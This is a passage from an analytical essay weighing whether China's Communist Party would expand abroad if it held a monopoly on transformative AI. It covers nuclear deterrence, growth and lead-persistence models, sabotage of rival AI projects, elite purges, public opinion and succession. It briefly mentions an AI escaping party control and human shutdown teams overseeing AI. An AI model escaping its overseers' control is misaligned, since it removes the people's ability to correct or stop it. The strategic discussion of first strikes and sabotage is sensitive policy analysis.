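AI would raise p by improving weapons and the plans for using them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue others without disabling their nuclear weapons, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure all at once, or with much better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat nuclear weapons too.

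Military dominance below the nuclear level would be enough for Beijing to take most of the territory it claims. Chinese officials reportedly think a landing on Taiwan would have a high risk of failure. That risk would fall sharply if AI could shut down the island's radar, power and communications before the fleet left port.

Scharre (2026) argues that the United States is losing its technological dominance because affordable drones and AI give small states and armed groups military power out of proportion to their size, as its conflict with Iran showed. His argument applies to technology that spreads, and a monopoly would by definition keep the most powerful AI from spreading. But Taiwan would keep the drones, mines and missiles it already had. The party would also need factories to produce newly designed weapons in large numbers, so it would probably gain an advantage in hacking well before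 it gained one in an amphibious invasion.

### Nuclear retaliation

In an attack on a nuclear-armed country, L could be the loss of China's largest cities. Setting L to 10,000 in the second row of the table lowers the total from +75 to −415, and the attack is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99.1%. The decision would then depend on whether AI could give party leaders that much confidence.

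Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that it probably could not. An attacker would have to destroy every enemy weapon, cut the enemy's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever they launched. All three are extremely hard:

- Seawater blocks radar, and a modern submarine makes less noise than the ocean around it. One surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.
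- Missile defences have under 30 minutes to find, track and hit warheads that travel among cheap decoys. The United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.
- Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell the crew to retaliate if the government has gone. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the likeliest way for AI to matter here, but an attacker could not test its malware on the real networks.

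Lalwani and Winter-Levy, like Fearon, doubt that anyone could rehearse a disarming strike. They add that a defender could respond cheaply without matching the attacker's AI, by covering roads with netting or carrying its missiles on faster trucks.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that most of these obstacles are a matter of money. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. That advantage would reverse if AI brought the interceptor down to $100,000. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The AI leader could then afford satellites that detect submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which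 he thinks might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral objection to one.

By his own figures, eliminating research and administration would cut costs only by a factor of two or three, because together they made up between about half and 70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examined. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper parts and production. He expects AI to make parts cheaper, but he has less evidence for that. Cheaper hardware also would not let the attacker rehearse the attack.

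The sceptics' case is weaker if AI improves very suddenly. OpenAI has considered what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made about a century's worth of progress, and a class of submarines meant to stay hidden for decades could be obsolete before the last one entered service. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that a fast enough jump could outpace the defenders' countermeasures. Rivals might not notice the jump if it came from the leader getting better at analysing satellite data it already collected.

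The party's task would differ from Washington's. The United States has no truck-mounted nuclear missiles for Beijing to find, but American submarines can reach open ocean directly from either coast. Beijing would also have to consider seven other nuclear-armed states, which might react badly to the mere prospect of a Chinese monopoly. Horowitz (2026) expects states to use AI in more dangerous ways when they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack, with a greater risk of escalation at machine speed.

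Nuclear weapons would therefore probably continue to protect the countries that have them from conquest.

### The cost of occupation

AI could also lower C after a victory by replacing many of the local interpreters, informers and police an occupier depends on. In the Philippines, for example, software could monitor every phone call in Tagalog, and armed drones could patrol every road.

Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost in Vietnam and to the Taliban despite unquestioned technological superiority. It struggled partly because its soldiers could not tell fighters from farmers, which AI might help with, and partly because too few people were willing to fight for the governments it supported. Better surveillance would not have made those governments popular. The party might care less about popularity, but its control of Xinjiang depended on decades of rule, a large police force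 and millions of Han Chinese residents, none of which it would have in Luzon.

AI would also raise G in some ways and lower it in others. If robots could mine copper without local workers, a conqueror would no longer need the population to cooperate, and a thinly populated country with rich deposits would become more attractive to conquer. Captured engineers would be worth less to a government whose AI could already do their work. That would weaken the usual objection that skilled workers would flee a conquered city, but it would also give the government less reason to take the city.

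### Coalitions and lost trade

Countries that could not resist China separately might resist it together, or refuse to trade with it. Their success would depend largely on how much of the world's output China controlled.

Tom Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. Since AI and robots can do the work of people, a country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output and then still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

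Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose k is 0.01 and one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1. After 40 years the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller, and after 49 years it is about 51 times the size. The equation gives infinite output in year 50, so it must stop applying before then. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

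Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with each other grow more as a single economy would. If the leader produced a quarter of the world's output, the other countries could form a bloc with the remaining three quarters and outgrow the leader, so the leader needs more than half. Davidson thinks reaching that share is plausible, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar shift could take the United States to about 70%. China produces about a sixth of world output, and its share would reach about 60% if the ratio of its output to everyone else's rose eightfold. Davidson thinks China would have a particularly good chance if superintelligence required a lot of industrial construction.

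Past that halfway point, the leader would be larger than any coalition against it. A coalition could still hurt the leader by withholding something essential, such as parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, which no country can make alone. Davidson gives the example of a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. But the leader would still be ahead and might recover quickly, so it could decide that lasting dominance was worth a short slump. It could also avoid the slump by gradually reducing its dependence on other countries.

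This matters for China because restraint has helped it profit from trade since the late 1970s. The benefit of restraint might grow at first and shrink later. AI would be most valuable when combined with foreign factories, workers and minerals, so in AI's first years the leading country would have strong reasons to keep its foreign customers. The party would lose least by breaking with them once robots could build more robots from materials that China controlled.

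### Whether others could copy the leader

Davidson thinks the best objection to his argument is that followers could copy the leader's technology. They can buy a product, take it apart and learn from it instead of having to discover the technology themselves. Companies with advanced AI would also want to sell it abroad, and the new robots might be made in German factories. A government could stop the technology from spreading only with a large and costly effort. Davidson doubts that the United States would make such an effort unless a small group seized power or Washington and its allies set out to leave authoritarian states behind.

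The party could more easily order its companies not to sell, but it would still have to give up the revenue. So far, Chinese labs have let anyone download some of their best models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates how easily other countries could copy Chinese technology. If AI made research in China a hundred times faster, foreign engineers without comparable AI would still need months to take apart and reproduce a Chinese machine, which would be obsolete by then. A six-month lead at that speed would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress. Spying would also become harder if AI laboratories had no human researchers to bribe.

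Davidson answered that the followers would also have AI, either their own weaker systems or the leader's, bought from competing companies. He conceded that a six-month gap might still be too long to close while AI was improving that fast. If the improvement then levelled off and factories took years to build, the followers could catch up in AI before the leader had pulled far ahead in industry. Kokotajlo and Davidson therefore disagree mostly about how soon robots could build more robots. Kokotajlo thinks the leader might have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by the time the followers caught up in AI, and Davidson is less sure.

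A Chinese monopoly would favour Kokotajlo's side, since foreigners would have no comparable AI to help them copy. But the monopoly would have to last long enough for the party to build the factories.

### How long a lead might last

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a mathematical model at RAND, an American research organisation, to find out when a short lead becomes permanent. It has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. In the simplest version, where hardware is plentiful, two equations matter:

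yearly change in quality gap = head start + a × quality gap + b × use gap

yearly change in use gap = head start + c × quality gap + d × use gap

The signs of a and d show whether each gap tends to close (negative) or widen (positive) by itself. b measures how much the AI improves with wider use, and c measures how much its use grows as the AI improves. The gaps eventually close if a + d is negative and ad is greater than bc.

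In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would fade by itself. But b and c are both 0.9, and the lead grows because bc (0.81) is greater than ad (0.04). In another example, a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The lead disappears because ad (0.0625) is greater than bc (0.005). Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware and turn the shortage into a barrier against the follower.

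Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values, giving the leader a head start of three to 24 months. The leader's advantage tended to fade in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, its income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and about 96% of those runs involved AI that improved itself.

These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the parameter *a* evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so more than 60% of the runs had a self-reinforcing lead in AI quality by assumption. In the runs where the gap was growing but had not reached a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

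Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong campaign to deny the leader chips and slow its research prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the extreme cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the extreme cases with self-improving AI. Other governments would therefore have a strong reason to act early against a Chinese lead, before they could be sure it was dangerous.

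The model leaves out alliances and most trade, and assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and stays under control. Sytsma also says that economic dominance would not necessarily let the leading country force others to obey. North Korea still resists the United States and South Korea, which have about 1,000 times its economic output, according to Winter-Levy.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that having AGI would not automatically make China or the United States dominant. A government would have to find tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and turn the results into wealth, weapons or influence. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power: economic growth, control of information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Some of these could weaken the leading country.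 An AI that escaped the party's control could threaten its rule, as could millions of Chinese workers who had lost their jobs.

The argument is strongest for the first years of a lead, when the party would still be rebuilding its army and factories around the new technology. It weakens if AI can do much of that rebuilding.

### Stopping rivals from building their own

With a monopoly, the party would have a reason to interfere abroad even if it did not want anything foreigners owned. Any country that built equally powerful AI would end the monopoly and might threaten party rule. A Chinese leader would also have good grounds to fear American interference. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and run an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI.

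Conquering every country with a capable laboratory would be a very expensive way to deal with this. The party would have several cheaper options.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Underselling | offer AI so cheaply that foreign laboratories cannot make money | governments could subsidise them, and sales help others copy |
| Controlling chips | restrict chips and the machines that make them, and track those already sold | rivals already own millions of chips |
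| Sabotage | corrupt training runs or damage data centres | the party would have to keep doing it, and victims could retaliate |
| Inspections | make every country open its data centres under a treaty | others would want the party to give up its lead first |
| Client governments | help friendly politicians into office and have them close laboratories | the party would need control over many countries' politics |

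Using invented numbers again, suppose sabotage has a 90% chance of success, costs 2, loses 20 if it fails, brings a security gain of 15 and wins no land, so G is zero. The total is +11, slightly better than the +9.5 for conquest. A party that cared about security and not territory would choose sabotage. It would attempt conquest only where methods short of conquest failed or where it also wanted the land.

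Taiwan is the clearest case of a place it wants anyway, and its chip factories would add a security motive.

Elsewhere, a ban on rival AI would probably become more intrusive with time, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model on fewer chips. Inspectors might begin with a few dozen giant data centres, but later they would have to watch universities and small companies too. The party could end up at level four, supervising research, electricity use and computer sales in Brazil or Germany because it feared what somebody there might build.

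Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue that nuclear-armed countries can resist coercion on matters they consider vital, even when they are much weaker. An American president might well consider the US AI industry vital and refuse to give it up. The party would then have to choose between tolerating a rival and risking nuclear war.

### The threat of sabotage

Rivals could use sabotage against China too. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, others would disrupt it, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and escalating to strikes on its data centres. They expect this threat to deter every government from trying, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and want to make it safer with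 clear warnings about which actions would provoke a response, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them.

If they are right, the party may never get a monopoly. But the threat of attack could also make a leading country more dangerous. If the party were months ahead and expected the Americans to attack its data centres, it could slow down and let foreigners inspect them. It could also hide the project, race to finish it, or disable American cyber forces and data centres first. In the formula, the fear of an attack raises D. If D rises from 20 to 40 in the last row of the table, the total goes from +9.5 to +29.5.

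The party has itself been the target of such a calculation. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but China went on to test a bomb in 1964.

The risk of war depends heavily on how suddenly AI gives one country an advantage. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) relays an argument that if the benefits come gradually, a country falling behind has little reason to attack, because a war would hurt it more than being second. If the benefits are sudden and decisive, on this argument, the country must attack while it still can or accept permanent inferiority. A leading country that expected its rivals to reason this way would have a reason to strike first.

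An essay published by Perry World House argues that preventive war over AGI is unlikely because AGI would change politics and war less than many people assume. That is reassuring only if leaders share this view. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making them more likely to share it by improving the United States' ability to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, so that coming second would not be a catastrophe. If the United States were confident it could survive a Chinese lead in AI, it would have less reason to sabotage China's AI development, and Beijing would have less reason to strike first.

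The danger would probably be greatest while the leader was pulling ahead. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if it comes early, since damaging a data centre does little once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI. That moment could be hard to detect. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive at one identifiable point, so a government might attack a project that was years from success or ignore one that had already succeeded.

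### Expansion into space

The party could also expand into space, where nobody lives. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country whose robots could build solar collectors, mines and factories across the solar system might eventually control far more energy than everyone on Earth combined, without changing any borders on Earth.

Davidson explains that space could also make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, a leader would eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and others would catch up. But if the leader had taken most of the solar system's energy and materials by then, rivals with equally good technology would have almost no resources to use it on. He thinks control of more than 99.9% of those resources might also let a country secure whatever lies beyond the solar system.

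He leaves open whether the leading country could take nearly everything. A country with 60% of the world's output might get only 60% of the resources in space, especially if others realised what was at stake and used their own rockets or threatened war. It would get much more if it arrived first and could use its first factories to build others faster than rivals could catch up. It might also persuade other governments to stand aside by promising to respect their independence on Earth.

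The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which China joined in 1983, forbids states from claiming territory in space but does not clearly forbid them from using resources they find there. A country that nobody could challenge would also have little to fear from breaking the treaty.

The obstacles that have protected China's neighbours mostly don't apply in space. An asteroid has no population to resist, no trade that China would lose by taking it, and no treaty ally to defend it, so it would be at least as easy to keep as the reefs China has taken by force. A party with little interest in ruling foreigners could still want the resources, or want to stop a rival from getting them first. It could end up owning almost everything that humanity might later use without taking any country's land or replacing its government.

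## Who would decide, and what would constrain them

The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, but very few of them have any say over war and peace, and Xi Jinping can overrule those who do. With a monopoly on transformative AI, he or a successor might be able to govern without much help from other members. The party's conduct would then depend on one person's aims and on what could still stop him.

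### Which dictatorships start wars

Some kinds of dictatorship start far more conflicts than others. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks classifies dictatorships by whether members of the regime can punish the leader for a foreign policy failure and whether the regime is mainly civilian or military.

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Nobody can check the leader |
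|---|---|---|
| Civilian | machine, such as China after Mao | boss, such as Stalin or Mao |
| Military | junta, such as Argentina in 1976–83 | strongman, such as Idi Amin in Uganda |

Weeks built her measures from country specialists' answers to questions about each regime, such as whether people needed the leader's personal favour to get high office and whether the politburo was a rubber stamp. She examined which governments started militarised disputes between 1946 and 1999. Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while the other three types were more likely to start disputes.

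She gives different reasons for each type. The civilian officials who run a machine tend to be sceptical of force and can remove a leader who gambles and loses. Officers in a junta can also remove their leader, but are more likely to see force as a normal tool. Bosses and strongmen answer to nobody, and the struggle to become one favours ruthless people.

A small difference in the yearly risk of war can become a large one if a regime lasts for decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has a 2% chance of starting a war in any year and a boss has a 4% chance. Over 20 years, the chance of starting at least one war would be 33% for the machine and 56% for the boss.

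The comparison has a weakness, because a country surrounded by enemies may be more likely both to fight and to end up under military rule. China's history fits the categories only loosely. Mao fought in Korea and attacked India, but his government signed six border settlements between 1960 and 1963, mostly on terms that favoured the other country. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, after Mao's death, when party elders could again restrain one another.

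### From a committee to one man

By Weeks's criteria, China under Xi has moved from a "machine", in which civilian elites can hold the leader accountable, towards a "boss" regime, in which they can't. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader.

Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* that Xi has moved most decisions into smaller groups, which he chairs and in which almost everyone else ranks below him. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, used to be nominally equal, and they debated policy and sometimes overruled the general secretary. Now Xi gets a briefing book with several options before a meeting, and what he says becomes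 policy. A Politburo member who stalls risks being purged.

The change has gone furthest in the armed forces. The Central Military Commission, which commands them, had seven members in 2022, including its chairman, Xi. A purge began the next year in the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, and later reached two former defence ministers, according to Fakti.bg's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

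On 28 August 2026 the legislature's standing committee removed Zhang Youxia and Liu from the state commission, leaving Xi and one other active member, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The other member is Zhang Shengmin, who had replaced He Weidong, according to Business Standard's *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (2026). The party's parallel commission holds the real power, and by late August the party had not announced that the two men had lost their seats on it. Under the Anti-Secession Law, the state commission and the cabinet decide whether to use force against Taiwan.

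The purge has also removed many officers in the ranks below. *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that more than 100 senior officers had probably been purged since 2022. Li notes that Zhang and Liu were among the few generals on active duty with battlefield experience, which both gained fighting against Vietnam.

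Zhang's fall also matters because he had his own standing and could have told Xi that an invasion was likely to fail. According to an analysis relayed by Okezone's *Jenderal Senior China Dipecat dan Diselidiki, Isu Suksesi Kepemimpinan Xi Jinping Mencuat* (2026), his authority predated Xi's consolidation of power. He was 75, and Xi had kept him on past the usual retirement age, which observers took as a sign of trust. The officers who replace him will owe their positions to Xi and have seen what happened to Zhang, so they may be less willing to give such a warning.

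The purge probably makes a war less likely for now, since China would be fighting under new and nervous commanders, but it could make a badly judged war more likely later. The political scientist Tyler Jost found that China is most prone to miscalculate in a crisis when its institutions block or distort information on its way to the top, according to the Fairbank Center's *Foreign Relations and Security*. Jost offers this as a challenge to the simpler idea that personal rule itself causes blunders. A leader as powerful as Xi could still be well informed if he made sure accurate information reached him.

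Shih thinks Xi listens to experts, but that interest groups choose which experts reach him and politics sometimes overrides their advice. During the pandemic, Chinese officials knew that foreign mRNA vaccines worked better but sold only domestic ones to protect Chinese industry. Shih thinks Xi sincerely wants unification with Taiwan but is unwilling to take a very big risk to achieve it, because otherwise he would already have done so. He thinks Russia's failure to conquer Ukraine quickly probably made Xi more cautious. If Shih is right, Xi has held back because an invasion might fail, and AI could greatly reduce that risk.

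### How AI could weaken the remaining checks

Even a boss needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will report and carry out orders, and workers whose output funds the state. Each group can limit what he does, even without a vote.

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The party jailed him, and his army went in under other officers, but his refusal gave party leaders reason to worry about how many others would refuse. Drones that obeyed a central command would remove that worry. Xi Jinping, who has spent three years purging his generals, has a strong reason to want such weapons.

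AI could also replace many of the officials who now pass information upwards. That might correct the problem Jost identified, because a system that read every report and intercepted message would have no career to protect. But developers worried about their own careers might train it to avoid conclusions that Xi disliked.

Taxpayers would lose influence if robots and software produced most of the country's wealth. Oil has had a similar effect in some countries. Saddam Hussein paid for his eight-year war with Iran with oil income and foreign loans, so he depended much less on ordinary taxes than most wartime leaders do.

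A short formula shows why this matters. Let B be what the leader himself gains from a war, C what the country loses, and s the share of those losses that he feels, because the people who suffer them can punish him. He gains from the war if

B − sC > 0

Suppose a war's gains (B) are 20 and its losses (C) are 60. A leader who feels half of the losses gets a total of 20 − 30 = −10 and stays at peace. If AI means he feels only a tenth of them, the total rises to 20 − 6 = +14, which favors war even though the war itself and his ambitions are the same.

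A return to collective leadership would help less than Weeks's findings suggest. Officials under collective leadership restrain their leader mainly because they fear defeat and its consequences. If victory were almost certain, they would have less reason to object, and some would want to share the credit. A committee might still stop a leader from starting a war out of anger, but it might readily agree to take Taiwan.

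The leader would still depend on the people who maintained the AI, however much it could do. An engineer who could change its instructions might be more dangerous to him than any general, because a single change could turn every drone against him. He would probably divide access among several people and have them watch one another. They would then have some power over him, though far fewer people would have such power than do today.

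### A party that wants brakes

Party leaders appear to understand this danger. Shih points to a speech at Davos in which Ding Xuexiang, a Standing Committee member who oversees science and technology, said that China could not go all out on AI without knowing how to brake. In Shih's reading, party leaders fear that someone abroad or inside the party could use AI to seize power from them.

Shih therefore expects the party to put people in government agencies and companies to stop an AI system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, already has someone who can shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team for this. A shutdown might happen if a model produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Shih infers this from how the party treats the internet, and he does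 not claim to have seen such a team at DeepSeek.

The fear of losing control might slow the party down before it got a monopoly. Shih thinks officials would want people to check an AI's output even if the AI had been very reliable, which would remove much of its speed advantage. The same fear might also limit how the party used a monopoly. A leader who did not fully trust an AI would hesitate to let it command his nuclear forces or run a foreign country.

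The controls on AI are meant to protect the party. A cyberattack on Japan's power grid would not threaten party rule the way uncensored news in Shanghai would, so the people able to stop an AI from carrying out the attack might not object. They would restrain expansion only if it put the party's control at risk, for instance because an AI fighting abroad had to act without waiting for approval.

Analysts disagree about how much the party wants very powerful AI. In February 2025 Xi met the founder of DeepSeek, and large Chinese companies rushed to adopt its models. But AEI's *China's AI Strategy* argues that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI, citing an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI whose main message was to keep development "application-oriented". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese developers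 compete on efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines. It names DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions who talk about AGI.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, answers that China is pursuing wide adoption and AGI at once, by routes that include large language models, AI modelled on the brain, and AI that learns by controlling robots. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) goes further and finds AGI-linked targets in national plans. It also describes an effort to bind AGI models to the party's system of government, which would fit Shih's account of the constraints.

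CNAS considered four interpretations of Beijing's approach to AGI and concluded that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. It found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community did not organise itself around AGI as Silicon Valley does, and might never do so. This mixed interpretation seems the safest, and it suggests that party leaders may not have decided what they would do with a monopoly on AI. If so, knowing their present intentions would be of little help in predicting what they would do.

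### Whether a secure party would relax

Delaney hopes that a party with nothing left to fear would relax its control at home. If Beijing bullies its neighbours because it feels threatened, it might also bully them less once it felt secure.

Chan gives the best support for the premise, arguing that China's push for technological self-reliance, its search for trade routes that rivals cannot close, and its military pressure around Taiwan are meant to protect the party, the economy and China's territory. Other countries see each step as aggressive and respond, which makes Beijing feel less safe. A monopoly on transformative AI would end that cycle for the party, because no foreign export ban or naval blockade could seriously hurt it.

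The hope fails for Taiwan. A monopoly would largely satisfy the first two goals she lists for China, a stable regime and a prosperous economy, but not the third, because Taiwan would still govern itself. The party would have no more need to deter Taiwan's independence and a much better chance of ending its self-rule. Greater Chinese security would do more to protect South Korea and Japan. Beijing objects to American bases and radars there mainly because they threaten China, and it could ignore them if they no longer did.

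Other motives would point the opposite way. Fear of a stronger country now helps restrain nationalists, who want Taiwan back and want foreigners to show China respect, and any leader who wants to be remembered as greater than Mao. Wounded pride explains Beijing's six-year punishment of Norway over a Nobel Peace Prize better than danger does. Insecurity has also sometimes made the party more generous to its neighbours, as China's border settlements showed.

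Leaders may feel threatened even when they are safe. By 1936 Stalin had defeated every serious rival, and over the next two years his police shot more than 600,000 people. Xi has no organised opponent and has purged more generals in his third term than in his first two. He may know of threats that outsiders do not, but a leader who has promoted only loyal people can always suspect that their loyalty is false. The same suspicion could lead him to see a small laboratory in Canada as a threat to a Chinese monopoly on transformative AI.

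Taiwan is a more hopeful case. In 1987 Chiang Ching-kuo lifted martial law there while his Nationalist party was rich and firmly in control, and in 1991 his successor stopped treating Beijing's government as a rebellion to be put down. The party's confidence at home helped make these changes possible. But the Nationalists also depended on American support, faced a growing opposition movement and had no chance of reconquering the mainland, and a party with a monopoly on AI would face no comparable pressure.

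Greater security would probably reduce some of Beijing's demands on other countries, especially those about foreign armies near its borders. It would not reduce the wish to take Taiwan, and it would remove the fear that now restrains nationalism.

### What Chinese citizens say about force

Surveys on the use of force mostly concern Taiwan, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li surveyed 1,824 people across China online in 2020 and 2021 and asked them to judge several policies separately. About 55% supported a full-scale war to unify with Taiwan, and about a third opposed it. But milder policies, such as economic sanctions or keeping the status quo, had similar support, and only about 1% of respondents rejected every policy except war.

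In 2025 the Carter Center and Emory University asked more than 2,000 people whether they agreed that the Taiwan problem should not be resolved by force "under any circumstances", and about 55% agreed. Taken alone, this survey seems to show a majority for peace, and the other seems to show a majority for war. Many people probably prefer peace but would accept a war that their government called necessary.

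Jessica Chen Weiss compared several earlier surveys in 2019 and found that majorities wanted China to rely more on its military strength and spend more on defence. Younger people, elites and frequent internet users were more hawkish. These findings give little reason to expect China's next generation of leaders to be less willing to use force, though people often become more cautious once they are responsible for the consequences.

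Censorship makes all these figures uncertain. Researchers can measure how far people hide their views with a list experiment. They give half the sample a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has revealed their own answer. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method and found that between 50% and 70% of people supported the party, compared with more than 90% when surveys asked directly.

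Nobody knows whether people hide their views about war to the same extent, or whether they overstate or understate their support for it. The official policy is peaceful unification backed by the threat of force, so a cautious person could safely say they support or oppose war. Censorship also shapes what people sincerely believe, since few have read an argument in a Chinese newspaper for leaving Taiwan alone.

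Public opinion restrains the party a little today, because losing a war would anger the people who had supported it at the start. That restraint would weaken if AI could find and silence critics before they organised. Public opinion would still matter, because future leaders would come from the public.

### After Xi

Xi turned 73 in June 2026 and has no designated successor. Shih says naming one has failed in the past because it puts the chosen person in great danger. Lin Biao, Mao's chosen heir, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country.

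After Mao's death in 1976, veterans who had known one another since the 1930s settled the succession fairly peacefully, though they arrested his widow and her allies. Shih says today's Politburo members lack such bonds. They come from separate bureaucracies, and Xi probably prefers that they do not trust one another. Shih expects the next transition to be more ruthless, though officials from the arms industry might steady it by backing any leader who kept subsidising the industry.

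Transformative AI would greatly raise the stakes of the struggle to succeed Xi. If the system obeyed only him, his death could leave no one with recognised authority over it, and whoever gained access first might keep power for life. A rival faction would therefore have a strong reason to act before he died. A foreign victory could help a new leader prove himself, but he might be too busy at home to attempt one.

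A new leader can transform foreign policy quickly. Within five months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors had helped end the Korean War. Deng Xiaoping stopped supporting most of the foreign insurgents Mao had armed. The Yongle emperor invaded Vietnam against his father's written instructions.

This limits how much anyone can learn from studying Xi. Suppose each leader has a 10% chance of wanting to expand far beyond China's present claims. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of five successive leaders wants to is

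1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%

If each of five successive leaders had a 20% chance of being expansionist, the chance that at least one would be is 67%. These numbers are invented, and real leaders are not independent, since each tends to promote people who resemble him. A leader could also try to bind his successors by training the AI to follow his wishes after his death, which might preserve restraint as easily as ambition.

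Without such a constraint, expansion becomes more likely over time. A leader who holds back can't stop the next one from expanding, and a country taken while nobody can resist regains its independence only if a later leader gives it back. The party has never given back Tibet, and Moscow gave up the Baltic states only when the Soviet Union was collapsing. Over several generations, how far China expands with a monopoly on AI might therefore depend more on its most ambitious leader than on its typical one.
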